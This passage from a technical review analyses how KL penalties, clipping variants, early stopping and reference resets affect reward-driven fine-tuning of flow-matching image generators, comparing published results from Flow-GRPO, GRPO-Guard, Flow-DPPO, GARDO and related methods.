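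This argument is only partly right for Flow-GRPO. Training never changes the distribution of starting noise, so the model still starts from the noise that the base model would have turned into the lost images. At the first step, the penalty still pulls the velocity back towards the base model's. After that, the paths may no longer pass through the noisy images that would have led to the lost ones, and the penalty can't act on noisy images the model doesn't reach. Most of the pull towards the lost images therefore has to come from the earliest steps, where the penalty has the least weight. This may be why a KL term doesn't guarantee variety on other rewards either. On the object task, the model that Zhang and Liu tested had lost a third of its diversity despite training with β = 0.04.

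## How much training does the KL term cost, and can early stopping replace it?

Critics of the KL term claim that it slows learning, that it lowers the reward a model finally reaches, and that developers could get the same benefits by stopping a KL-free run early. The evidence for slower learning is good, although the size of the delay varies widely. There is little evidence of a lower final reward at the settings people use. The early-stopping claim is harder to judge because most published comparisons use only the last checkpoint of each run.

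### The delay

Liu and colleagues plotted learning curves with and without the penalty for their three tasks, covering about 5,000 training steps on the object task, 1,200 on the text task and 3,000 on PickScore. The penalty slows early training, but with enough extra steps the model trained with it reaches about the same reward as the one trained without it.

They don't quantify the delay, but the KL-free object run by He and colleagues allows a rough estimate. It started from the same base model and reached 0.95 after 2,000 steps. If steps in the two codebases are comparable, which is uncertain, training with the penalty took about 2.5 times as many steps. Computing the base model's prediction also adds roughly a quarter to the computation for each recorded step, so the penalty could roughly triple the GPU hours.

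The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* also reports a substantial slowdown from the KL term in its four runs on the text task with and without β = 0.04. It attributes this to the term acting as a "persistent hard constraint" throughout training. "Hard" is an overstatement, because the penalty has no gradient at the first update, when the current and base models are identical, and its pull grows only as the model moves away from the base.

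Wan and colleagues' discrete flow model, FUDOKI, learned the object task at a similar pace with the KL penalty (β = 0.01) and without it (β = 0). This may be because they average the log-probability ratio over all the image's tokens before putting it into the penalty, so increases and decreases cancel. For example, if a change multiplies the probability of half the sampled tokens by 1.1 and divides the probability of the other half by 1.1, the estimated penalty is zero even though the model's predictions have changed everywhere.

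### From a small delay to an unreachable target

A model with a single number shows how the same kind of penalty can be almost free in one run and very expensive in another. Let d be the distance training has moved the model from its base, and suppose the reward pushes d upwards at a constant rate g. The penalty is quadratic in d, so it pulls back in proportion to d:

rate of change of d = g − k·d

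Here k is proportional to β. Without the penalty, d grows at a constant rate, but with it, d levels off towards g/k, where the reward's push and the penalty's pull cancel. If a task requires moving d a fraction f of the way to g/k, the penalised run needs −ln(1 − f)/f times as many steps as the KL-free run.

| Distance the task requires, as a share of the balance point | Steps needed, relative to KL-free training |
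|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.56 |
| 99% | 4.65 |
| 100% or more | Never gets there |

The table shows why a tenfold uncertainty in β matters. A β that adds only 5% to the training steps would put the same target out of reach if it were ten times larger. The table can't be used to predict the delay in an actual run, because real networks move in many directions at once and the push from the reward changes during training.

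The value of β is uncertain even for *Flow-GRPO*. One version of the paper gives 0.04 for the object and text tasks and 0.01 for PickScore, while another gives 0.004 and 0.001. My guess is that the difference comes from a factor of √h that some code, such as verl-omni's scheduler, leaves out. With ten steps, 0.04 in such code would correspond to 0.004 in the formula. Anyone copying β from the paper should check which formula their code uses.

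### Does the final reward fall?

In principle, the KL penalty can lower the final reward, because the optimum of a penalised objective can't have a higher average reward than the optimum of the reward alone. At β = 0.04 the reduction should be negligible, and Liu and colleagues' penalised models finished level or nearly level with the KL-free ones on all three tasks.

The final reward can even be higher with a penalty. Ping and colleagues trained FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, a recent flow-matching generator, on four rewards at once: PickScore, HPSv2, a CLIP score and GenEval2 (a harder successor to GenEval). They tried three penalty strengths, and a moderate one (β = 0.001) gave a higher final GenEval2 score than training without a penalty. None of the other rewards ended lower.

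The four rewards compete strongly. When Ping and colleagues trained this generator with Flow-GRPO on GenEval2 alone, it scored 84.5 out of 100, compared with 46.8 when they trained it on all four rewards.

Like Xue and colleagues, they normalise each reward's advantage separately and add the results with equal weight. Suppose an image looks attractive but has the wrong number of objects. It might get advantages of −1 from GenEval2, 0 from CLIP, and +1 each from PickScore and HPSv2. The total is +1, so training reinforces the image, including its wrong count. Two preference models that reward the same style can together outweigh GenEval2, the only reward that checks the objects.

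Ping and colleagues attribute the improvement to the penalty suppressing early reward hacking on the preference models, which keeps the gradients from the different rewards balanced. They don't explain why the penalty would restrain style more than composition. A likely reason is that a change of style affects the whole picture. The penalty sums squared changes over the latent, so shifting every value incurs ten times the penalty of shifting a tenth of them by the same amount, and shifting a tenth may be enough to add an object.

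The ablation covers one generator and one set of rewards, and training in this setup can be unstable. One baseline with the same generator, rewards and sampler collapsed at epoch 480. Repeated runs would show whether the gain in GenEval2 is reliable.

### Why the results differ

The value of β explains surprisingly little of the variation between experiments.

| Experiment | Base model | Training reward | β | Result with the penalty |
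|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Object check | 0.04 | Slower at first, same final score |
| Liu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 0.01 | Slower at first, 94% of the KL-free gain |
| *GRPO-Guard* | Not stated | Text check | 0.04 | Substantially slower |
| He and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Object check | 0.01 | 0.81 against 0.94 after 2,000 steps |
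| He and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Text check | 0.01 | 0.86 against 0.92 after 600 steps |
| Tan and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | 0.001 | About 40% of the KL-free gain |
| Wan and colleagues | FUDOKI | Object check | 0.01 | Similar curves, same final score |
| Ping and colleagues | FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | Four rewards | 0.001 | Higher final GenEval2 score |

Differences in training length probably explain much of the disagreement between He and colleagues and Liu and colleagues. He and colleagues compared their models after 600 steps on text, less than half the length of the corresponding curve in *Flow-GRPO*, and after 2,000 steps on objects, about half the length. If a run is slower but would eventually catch up, comparing it too early makes it look permanently worse.

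He and colleagues' β of 0.01 was also stronger than it looks, because they didn't divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation in the two comparisons in the table. If that deviation is about 0.3, as in the giraffe example, their advantages are about a third as large as they would be in Flow-GRPO, so a β of 0.01 is equivalent to 0.033 there. The two teams may therefore have used nearly the same penalty.

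The gap between penalised and KL-free runs also depends on the reward. An object check has a maximum score of 1, so the KL-free run eventually levels off and the slower, penalised run can catch up. PickScore has no maximum that is easily reached, so a KL-free run can keep its lead by exaggerating whatever features raise the score. This may partly explain why Tan and colleagues' penalised run was so far behind.

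The effect of the sampler is the hardest to separate. Ping and colleagues used CPS and added noise in only three steps, drawn at random from the first half of generation, so their penalty presumably doesn't act directly on the late steps, where Flow-GRPO's is strongest. Some CPS code also doesn't divide the penalty by the noise variance. With their noise setting of 0.8, that division makes little difference early in generation but multiplies the penalty by about 55 for a step that ends at t = 0.1. The β values alone therefore don't show whether 0.001 under CPS is a weaker penalty than Flow-GRPO's 0.04.

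### When would stopping early do the same job?

The KL penalty and early stopping both keep the model closer to its base. If, at any given reward, a checkpoint from the KL-free run makes pictures as good and as varied as those from the penalised run, then the penalty would only slow training, and early stopping could replace it.

In the one-number model this is true by construction, since both runs pass through the same values of d. It can fail in a real network because the reward counteracts the penalty only for changes that increase it. A penalised model can then reach the same object score without the pale backgrounds, whereas stopping the KL-free run early limits useful and harmful changes together.

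Liu and colleagues argue from their learning curves that the penalty is "not empirically equivalent to early stopping", since the penalised model reaches the same reward and keeps its image quality. This is good evidence that the penalty improves the model at the end of training, but weaker evidence against early stopping, because a developer who stopped early would take the first checkpoint to reach a reward of 0.95. The KL-free run may have reached that reward long before the end and continued to deteriorate afterwards. This is plausible because the training method divides reward differences by their standard deviation, so even tiny differences keep producing full-sized updates.

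Early stopping could match the penalised model on DeQA only if nearly all of the 1.3-point fall came after the object score levelled off. The KL-free run by He and colleagues suggests that only some of the damage comes that late. When its object score reached 0.95, its ImageReward had fallen much less than that of Liu and colleagues' final KL-free model. But its HPSv3 score had already dropped sharply, so stopping there would still have produced worse pictures than the base model.

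The published final results also allow a rough comparison at equal reward. The estimates below assume that quality falls linearly as the KL-free run's reward rises. The first row needs no interpolation because both runs ended at the same reward, 0.95.

| Experiment and measure | Base model | End of KL-free run | KL-free run at the penalised run's reward | Penalised run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, objects: DeQA | 4.07 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
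| He and colleagues, objects: diversity | 21.84 | 15.91 | about 18.4 | 21.73 |
| Tan and colleagues, PickScore: DINO Vendi score | 5.14 | 2.82 | about 4.2 | 3.64 |

The penalty looks better than early stopping on the object task but worse on Tan and colleagues' preference task. The straight-line estimates could be wrong in either direction. Early checkpoints are better than estimated if quality holds up at first and collapses late, and worse if variety disappears in the first few hundred steps.

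Some direct evidence supports the first pattern. When Ping and colleagues trained FLUX.2-klein-base-9B on GenEval2 alone, PickScore, CLIP and HPSv2 scores on unrelated prompts rose at first under every method, then declined as training continued. Stopping near the peak would give better pictures but a lower object score, because GenEval2 was still improving. *GRPO-Guard* lists early stopping among the usual safeguards but likewise warns that it can leave a model undertrained.

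The developer also has to know when to stop. The training reward doesn't show when further training is doing damage, and held-out metrics detect only some of that damage. Choosing checkpoints by eye, as Black and colleagues did, is hard to do consistently across hundreds of prompts.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test would save checkpoints throughout both runs and compare held-out quality and diversity at equal training reward. It would also compare the runs at equal GPU hours, to account for the penalised run's extra forward passes. The stopping rule must be fixed in advance and use different prompts from the final evaluation, because picking the best of many KL-free checkpoints after the fact would favour early stopping. The test also needs several random seeds per setting and more than one β, since early stopping would probably beat an overly strong penalty even if it couldn't match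 a well-tuned one.

Existing experiments only partly test whether early stopping can replace the KL term. Wan and colleagues came close to comparing models at equal reward and equal training length, and their results favoured the penalised model. But if both models' rewards had already levelled off, an earlier checkpoint from the KL-free run might have done just as well. The main experiments in *GRPO-Guard* compare held-out scores at similar training rewards, but they test two clipping rules, both without a KL term.

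*The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) examines the trade-off between reward and divergence more systematically, training flow models on ImageReward at three settings of the balance between reward and KL penalty. It uses a KL-regularised form of adjoint matching instead of GRPO. Besides quality metrics, it tracks brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness, which reward hacking can push to extremes. These statistics would also be useful in a test of early stopping, because they can show a drift in style before it lowers preference-model scores. All three runs include a KL penalty, so they can't show what stopping a KL-free run early would achieve.

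Language-model research gives an idea of how much the random seed can matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a KL penalty with gradient regularisation, another way of restraining the update, and stops every run early. Across three seeds, the KL runs had win rates of 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, and reached their stopping points after 20 to 41 minutes. Gradient regularisation did better on every seed, but by only 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points, far less than the 13-point spread across the KL runs.

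## Without the KL term, what still limits how far the model moves?

With β = 0, the only explicit limit left in the GRPO objective is clipping, which compares the model with the old policy. *GRPO-Guard* argues that ordinary clipping fails in flow models and that a repaired version can prevent most of the damage "without relying on heavy KL regularization". The evidence that ordinary clipping fails is strong. The repaired version reduces the damage, but it still limits change only relative to the old policy, so the model can keep drifting from the base model.

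### What a shift does to the probability ratio

Clipping has no effect until the model has changed since it generated the batch. Liu and colleagues recommend settings that give two updates per round of sampling, each on half of the images. Every ratio is exactly 1 during the first update, so clipping can only affect the second.

Let μ_old be the old policy's mean for a step, μ the current model's, and d = μ − μ_old the shift between them. Write s for the standard deviation of the noise in the step, σ_t·√h. The old policy produced the recorded picture, so x_next = μ_old + s·z, where z is standard Gaussian noise. Putting this into the two log-probabilities gives:

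log r = ( ‖s·z‖² − ‖s·z − d‖² ) / (2s²) = z·d/s − ‖d‖²/(2s²)

The images in the second update were not used in the first, so z is independent of d. The term z·d/s is therefore noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of ‖d‖/s. The other term equals minus the KL divergence from the old policy, so the average log-ratio drops below zero as soon as the mean moves in any direction. This happens because the recorded images cluster around the old mean, and moving the mean makes a typical one less probable.

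The size of ‖d‖/s determines which term matters more. The table uses the textbook clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

| ‖d‖/s | Average log-ratio | Standard deviation | Ratios above 1.2 | Ratios below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.2 | 16% | 15% |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 14% | 81% |
| 20 | −200 | 20 | practically none | practically all |

At 0.2, the noise is ten times larger than the bias. The upper limit stops only updates with positive advantage, and the lower limit stops only those with negative advantage, so if the two kinds are equally common, clipping stops about 16% of all updates. Which ones it stops is random, because the shift in the mean is the same for all of them. At 20, the bias is ten times larger than the noise, and no sample comes near the upper limit.

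*GRPO-Guard* and *Flow-DPPO* both start from this formula but emphasise different terms. *GRPO-Guard* emphasises the bias, which keeps samples with positive advantage below the upper limit. *Flow-DPPO*, by Ping and colleagues, emphasises the noise and treats each ratio as a poor single-sample estimate of the true divergence. The two explanations apply to shifts of different sizes, with the boundary at ‖d‖/s = 2.

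### Why nothing reaches the upper limit

*GRPO-Guard*'s supplement reports how often clipping occurred in Flow-GRPO without a KL term. No ratios exceeded the upper limit. Many fell below the lower limit, but only at the last trained step, where the noise is weakest.

The bias can't fully explain the zero. The clipping range in these runs was 0.0001, and Flow-GRPO's code averages the log-probability over the latent, so the upper limit acts only when the true ratio exceeds about 700, which means its logarithm exceeds 6.55. By the formula, the noise along d must then be at least 6.55/(‖d‖/s) + (‖d‖/s)/2 standard deviations above average. This threshold is at least 3.6 for a shift of any size, so at most about one sample in 7,000 can reach the limit.

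The lower limit is much easier to reach. Once ‖d‖/s exceeds 3.6, more than half of the samples' ratios fall below it. The last step was evidently in this range, so *GRPO-Guard*'s diagnosis fits it well. At steps where almost no ratio falls below the lower limit, ‖d‖/s must be under about 1.7, and the noise is still larger than the bias. Ping and colleagues' account fits most steps better, if we add that the limit was too loose to matter.

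*TMPO* (2026) computes one ratio for the whole path from noise to image and finds that the bias is stronger. The ratio falls below the lower limit for most paths and reaches the upper limit for few. Adding up steps strengthens the bias because it grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. When ‖d‖/s = 1 at each step, one step has a bias of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, while ten steps have a total bias of −5 and a standard deviation of 3.2.

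*GRPO-Guard*'s claim that the positive updates which escape clipping do the harm is less certain. Ping and colleagues calculate how one update changes the divergence from the old policy, treating the mean as a free vector. To first order, an update with positive advantage increases the divergence only if log r is larger than the divergence. After a large shift, almost no sample meets this condition. The recorded pictures all lie near the old mean, so making any of them more probable pulls the current mean back toward it. The escaping updates at the last step may therefore be mostly corrective. The harmful ones are more likely to come from steps with smaller shifts, where the limit of 700 lets everything through.

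### How GRPO-Guard repairs clipping

*GRPO-Guard* first adds the bias back to the log-ratio, which leaves only z·d/s. The corrected log-ratio averages zero, so it is equally likely to be positive or negative for any sample.

Its spread still depends on the step, because s is large early in generation and small at the end. The method therefore multiplies by s:

s·( log r + ‖d‖²/(2s²) ) = z·d

It then clips the exponential of this quantity, with a range of 0.000002 for the object and text tasks and 0.000004 for PickScore. verl-omni's version averages over the latent here too, so for a 512 × 512 image the smaller range corresponds to a z·d of about 0.13 over the whole latent. With noise of 0.22 per step, many samples reach that limit when the shift ‖d‖/s is 0.6.

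The correction also changes the gradient. When the advantage is positive, the original objective pulls the mean towards the recorded picture, whereas the corrected one pushes it along z. The corrected update then moves away from the old mean exactly when z·d is positive. The corrected ratio exceeds 1 under the same condition, so the clipping test now matches the direction of the update.

Gradients are still uneven across the sampler's steps, because each is now proportional to the step size h, which varies. *GRPO-Guard* corrects this by dividing each step's loss by h. In Flow-GRPO, gradient magnitudes differ by a factor of about 20 between steps. The full GRPO-Guard method reduces this to about 2.5, so no single noise level dominates the training.

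An ablation on the text task adds these changes one at a time. Removing the bias alone considerably slows the decline in image quality. Multiplying by s slows it further, but the reward also grows slightly more slowly because clipping stops more of the high-advantage samples. Dividing by h recovers some of that speed and protects quality a little more. A different weighting, taken from TempFlow-GRPO, raises the reward much faster, but quality also starts to decline much earlier.

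### What the repair achieves

The next table compares GRPO-Guard with its KL-free baselines, Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and DanceGRPO on FLUX.1-dev. The quality average combines HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores, each divided by the base model's score, so 1.00 means no change.

| Generator, training reward, steps | Training score, baseline | Training score, GRPO-Guard | Quality average, baseline | Quality average, GRPO-Guard |
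|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, object check, 1,860 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text check, 480 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore, 1,020 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, object check, 1,260 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text check, 540 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

At nearly equal training scores, GRPO-Guard has the better quality average in every row. It also prevented forgetting on the text task, where the baseline's GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52, the same drop that He and colleagues saw, while GRPO-Guard's ended at 0.65. Human raters also preferred GRPO-Guard's images.

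In the PickScore row, the baseline's quality average rose by 16%, but its sample images show distorted bodies and nearly the same face for every seed. GRPO-Guard's samples keep varied faces and normal proportions, but the paper reports no diversity score.

Better clipping may not explain all of GRPO-Guard's improvement over the baselines. The baselines used a learning rate of 0.0003, while GRPO-Guard used 0.0001 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 0.0002 on FLUX. The reweighted loss makes these rates hard to compare, but a baseline with a lower learning rate would have been a useful control.

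The claim that repaired clipping makes the KL term unnecessary is weakest for the object task on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. GRPO-Guard recovered less than a third of the lost quality there, and PickScore still fell from 21.5 to 20.9. On the same generator and task, Liu and colleagues' model, trained with a KL weight of β = 0.04, kept the base model's PickScore. The two teams scored different prompts, so only the changes in PickScore are comparable, but the KL term appears to have protected quality better over a longer run.

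### Flow-DPPO measures the divergence directly

Ping and colleagues argue that re-centring the ratio treats a symptom, because each decision still depends on one draw of noise. Flow-DPPO drops the ratio limits and computes the divergence from the old policy exactly:

D = ‖μ − μ_old‖² / (2s²)

This costs nothing extra, because training already computes both means to obtain the ratio. Flow-DPPO blocks an update when D exceeds a threshold δ and one of these conditions also holds:

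- the advantage is positive and r is above 1
- the advantage is negative and r is below 1

In both cases the update would push the model further in the direction it has already moved. All other updates go through, however large D is, because they should bring the model back towards the old policy.

Without this exemption, a version that blocked every update beyond the threshold collapsed in training, because a model that had gone too far got no signal to return. Some noise remains because the check on direction still uses the ratio from a single sample. Ping and colleagues derive a more exact check, which compares log r with D instead of zero, but leave testing it to future work. The two checks nearly always agree when D is small.

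*DiffusionART* has since adapted the mask to deterministic sampling. Deterministic steps have no noise and so no usable divergence, so the method calculates the divergence they would have had if the sampler had added Flow-GRPO's noise.

Ping and colleagues set δ to 0.0000001 for Flow-DPPO with Flow-GRPO's sampler. If their code averages over the latent, as verl-omni's Flow-DPPO code does, this δ corresponds to a ‖d‖/s of about 0.11. An ordinary ratio test would be almost useless for a shift this small, because the noise would be about 17 times larger than the bias.

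The next table compares three methods, all using that sampler. Each cell gives the GenEval2 score out of 100 and then, in brackets, the final KL divergence from the base model in thousandths. The paper's separate test of β uses a run without the KL term as its baseline, which suggests that the runs in this table did not use it either. "Four rewards" means GenEval2, CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 together.

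| Generator and training reward | Flow-GRPO | GRPO-Guard | Flow-DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval2 | 56.6 (2.34) | 85.8 (2.05) | 78.9 (1.16) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, four rewards | 39.9 (3.81) | 47.8 (3.33) | 48.1 (2.49) |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, GenEval2 | 84.5 (0.77) | 82.8 (1.07) | 85.1 (0.17) |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, GenEval2, with guidance | 54.6 (1.36) | 78.8 (1.63) | 87.4 (0.51) |
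| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, four rewards | 46.8 (0.79) | 49.0 (1.01) | 57.7 (0.49) |

Flow-DPPO drifts least in every row and has the highest score in four of the five. With four rewards on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it scores 48.1 on GenEval2, compared with 39.9 for Flow-GRPO, and drifts about a third less. GRPO-Guard does almost as well in that setting, and it beats Flow-DPPO by seven points when GenEval2 is the only reward.

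On FLUX.2, GRPO-Guard drifted further than Flow-GRPO in all three settings. It still scored higher with guidance and with four rewards, so a model can move further from its base and still do well on its training task. But it scored lower than Flow-GRPO on unrelated prompts. After training on GenEval2 alone, GRPO-Guard's PickScore on those prompts was 18.45, down from the base model's 20.05, while Flow-GRPO's rose to 20.84. With four rewards, GRPO-Guard's was 21.99 and Flow-GRPO's was 22.62. Correctly centred clipping evidently doesn't guarantee that a model stays close to its base or keeps its other abilities.

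Flow-DPPO doesn't always do better on unrelated prompts. When FLUX.1-dev was trained on GenEval2 alone, PickScore on those prompts was 21.60 with Flow-DPPO, compared with 21.85 with Flow-GRPO and 21.91 for the base model.

When Ping and colleagues trained twice on each batch of images, Flow-DPPO kept improving, while Flow-GRPO levelled off or got worse. An effective limit on change matters more when images are reused because the model moves further from the policy that generated them.

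It is hard to tell whether Flow-DPPO's success comes more from measuring the divergence exactly or from setting a stricter limit. Flow-GRPO's clipping range of 0.0001 stops half of the negative updates only when the averaged divergence reaches about 0.0001, a thousand times Flow-DPPO's threshold. Ping and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO only at its recommended range. Testing tighter ranges would show whether ordinary clipping could match Flow-DPPO, although noise would make it increasingly arbitrary which updates are clipped.

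### How small steps add up

*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes clipping as a trust region around the old policy. That region, like the one Flow-DPPO enforces, moves with the model after every batch.

Suppose every batch moves a step's mean just far enough to reach the threshold δ. If n batches all move it in the same direction, the divergence from the base model is n²·δ. If the directions are random, the moves partly cancel and the divergence is about n·δ.

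For Flow-DPPO with four rewards on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the final divergence was 0.00249 and the threshold δ was 0.0000001. If the two figures use the same scale, the model's final divergence from its base was about 25,000 times the threshold. Because divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, reaching that level would take about 25,000 batches if the steps went in random directions, but only 158 if they all went in the same direction. Some of Ping and colleagues' runs went past 500 rounds of sampling, so the model could drift this far without exceeding the limit in any batch. Real updates fall somewhere between the two cases, but the reward function stays the same throughout training, so a change that raises the reward in one batch usually raises it in the next.

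The KL term's pull toward the base model is proportional to the distance from it, so it would resist the last of those 158 steps about 158 times as strongly as the first. Flow-DPPO's mask works the same way on every batch, however far the model has already moved. It slows the drift, which explains the lower figures in the table for runs of limited length, but it doesn't limit the total distance.

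Even with clipping, the policy can move past the clipping range within one batch. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on language models, gives an example with two possible outputs, each with probability 0.5 under the old policy. Training favours the first. With a clipping range of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding further change once the probabilities reach 0.6 and 0.4, at a KL divergence of 0.02. But it doesn't penalise further change either, so its value is the same at 0.999 and 0.001, where the divergence is 2.8. In a real network, updates from other samples can push the probabilities that far, because all outputs share the same weights.

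A method described without a KL term may still have code that penalises moving away from the base model. Passaro and colleagues found such a penalty in the public implementation of DiffusionNFT, although the DiffusionNFT paper doesn't mention it. It applies to the squared difference between the current and base models' velocities, with a default weight of 0.0001. Even a weight this small could matter, depending on how the code scales the rest of the loss. A DiffusionNFT run is therefore evidence that training works without a link to the base model only if this penalty was switched off.

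### Do low-rank adapters or short runs hold the model back?

The available evidence gives little reason to rely on low-rank adaptation to keep a model near its base, though it could plausibly help because it restricts the form of the weight changes. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning for language models, adapters perform about as well as full updates even at minimal rank. If a very small adapter can learn the task that well, it may also be able to exploit the reward. In image training, *GRPO-Guard*'s baselines used adapters of rank 32, and their images still deteriorated badly.

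A short run limits the damage because the drift has less time to accumulate. *GRPO-Guard* shows images from successive points of a text-training run in which quality starts to fall quickly around the middle. The lettering then spreads until it fills almost the whole picture. But the text run in the table lasted only 480 steps and still cut the baseline's quality average by 12%.

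## Can the penalty be changed to slow training less?

A constant KL penalty applies to every image, including the many whose reward is accurate. Researchers have tried to keep its protection while slowing training less by penalising fewer images, varying the penalty's strength, updating the reference model, or computing the divergence on other images. Any such design has to beat a constant penalty with a well-chosen β, which is simpler.

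### What a well-chosen β achieves

Passaro and colleagues tested that option with RAM, a forward-process method that penalises the squared difference between the current and base models' velocities. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at several values of β, with three random seeds each, and evaluated each run's first checkpoint to reach a target reward.

In the table, drift is the Fréchet distance between image features of the trained and base models, so lower values mean the trained model is closer to the base. Diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt, measured with DreamSim, which tracks human judgements of similarity. Times are relative to β = 2, and "not reached" means at least one seed missed the target.

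| β | Objects: time to 0.95 | Drift | Diversity | Text: time to 0.96 | Drift | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 133 | 0.163 | not tested | | |
| 2 | 1.00 | 117 | 0.170 | 1.00 | 219 | 0.128 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 113 | 0.184 | not reached | | |
| 4 | not reached | | | 1.85 | 138 | 0.185 |
| 5 | not tested | | | 2.05 | 137 | 0.192 |
| 6 | not tested | | | not reached | | |

At equal reward, a stronger penalty left the model closer to its base and its images more varied, but training took about 30% longer on objects and twice as long on text. Every run stopped at the target reward, so early stopping can't account for the benefit. These runs test the early-stopping argument better than the GRPO experiments do, though none used β = 0.

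The choice of algorithm affects training speed far more than the penalty does. Even at β = 3, RAM reached an object score of 0.95 about 44 times as fast as Flow-GRPO.

### Penalising only the doubtful images

GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, rests on the idea that only images with a misleading reward need a penalty. To find them, it compares the training reward with two auxiliary scores that training doesn't maximise, the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. An image's uncertainty is

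U = w(training reward) − average of w(auxiliary scores)

where w is the share of the batch that the image beats on a given score. Suppose a picture of a sign beats 95% of the batch on spelling, but only 20% on the Aesthetic Score and 30% on ImageReward. Its uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. A picture that beats 95%, 80% and 90% has an uncertainty of 0.10. GARDO applies the KL term only to the most uncertain images, about 10% of the total. Training still reinforces such an image if its advantage is positive, but the penalty holds the steps behind it closer to the reference.

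The 10% share of images that GARDO penalizes can change during training. GARDO raises the share by a tenth when the batch's average uncertainty exceeds its highest value over the last 20 epochs, and lowers it by a tenth when the average falls below the lowest. Win rates within a batch always average about one half unless images tie, so if the code follows the printed formula, the average uncertainty can change only through ties. As more images passed the object check, the rule would relax the penalty just as their rewards stopped differing. In practice the share stayed near 10%, so this probably mattered little.

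GARDO also replaces the reference with a copy of the current model whenever the KL loss passes 0.0001, or after 100 updates at the latest. Finally, it gives good images more weight if they are unlike the others in their group. It does this by multiplying each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured using features from the vision network DINOv3.

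He et al. first tested GARDO on a toy problem, in which a small diffusion model learns a mixture of Gaussian clusters. Several clusters earn a high reward, and the central one has only a tenth of the others' density under the base model. DDPO failed to raise the reward with a large β and collapsed with a small one. GARDO reached the maximum reward and found every high-reward cluster. But the diversity bonus alone also found the clusters, including the central one, so this is weak evidence for the gate or the resets.

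The image experiments are more informative. The table gives results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps on objects and 600 on text.

| Run | Object score | HPSv3 | Diversity | Text score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Constant KL | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
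| GARDO without diversity bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

GARDO matched or nearly matched the KL-free run's task score in the same number of steps, and kept most of the quality that the KL-free run lost. On the objects task, GARDO's gate and resets alone recovered 63% of the lost HPSv3. The constant penalty gave the best HPSv3 on both tasks, but a lower task score.

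HPSv3 is a fairer measure here than ImageReward or the Aesthetic Score, because GARDO uses those two to decide which images to penalise. The diversity bonus and the diversity metric also both rely on DINOv3, so the diversity score of 24.95 partly reflects training on the metric itself.

No run uses only the gate or only the resets, so it is unclear which restores the speed. GARDO may also train faster because its penalty is weaker on average. A β of 0.04 on 10% of the images averages 0.004 per image, while the constant-penalty run applies 0.01 to every image. That run also doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation, which makes its β act more like 0.03. A run with a β of 0.004 on every image would test this explanation, but He and colleagues don't report one.

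They also tried GARDO with DiffusionNFT, where the constant penalty had the same nominal β of 0.04. After 400 steps, the object score was 0.94 without a penalty, 0.72 with the constant penalty and 0.95 with GARDO. The HPSv3 scores were 5.66, 11.51 and 12.17, respectively. With the constant penalty, the object score was still only 0.90 after 1,200 steps. These results are strong for GARDO as a whole, although diversity remained a third below the base model's.

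A counting test provides evidence on the claim that a constant penalty blocks new behaviour. He and colleagues trained on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the base model draws correctly 1% of the time. GARDO reached 38%, compared with 28% for the KL-free run and 27% and 9% for runs with constant penalties of 0.01 and 0.04. On this test, the 0.04 penalty held the model back, but the 0.01 penalty made almost no difference. GARDO's lead over the KL-free run must come from something other than a looser constraint, perhaps the diversity bonus.

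### What a reset gives up

After a reset, the loss no longer refers to the base model. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, work out the consequence for an ideal case in which training reaches the optimum before each reset. Every round multiplies an image's probability by a factor proportional to exp(R/β), so after K rounds

p_K(x) ∝ p_base(x)·exp(K·R(x)/β)

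This is the same optimum that a constant penalty would have with β divided by K. GARDO's 2,000-step object run resets its reference about 20 times or more, so in the ideal case a β of 0.04 would have the same effect as a constant β of 0.002. In the turtle example, the extra reward needed to make writing the number more common than drawing it correctly would fall from 0.30 to 0.015.

Real rounds end long before their optimum, so the loss of protection is smaller than this. Another drawback of resets, which some language-model training also uses, is that they make unrewarded drift permanent. If backgrounds have turned slightly pale by the time of a reset, pale backgrounds become the new standard, and the penalty then discourages a return to natural ones.

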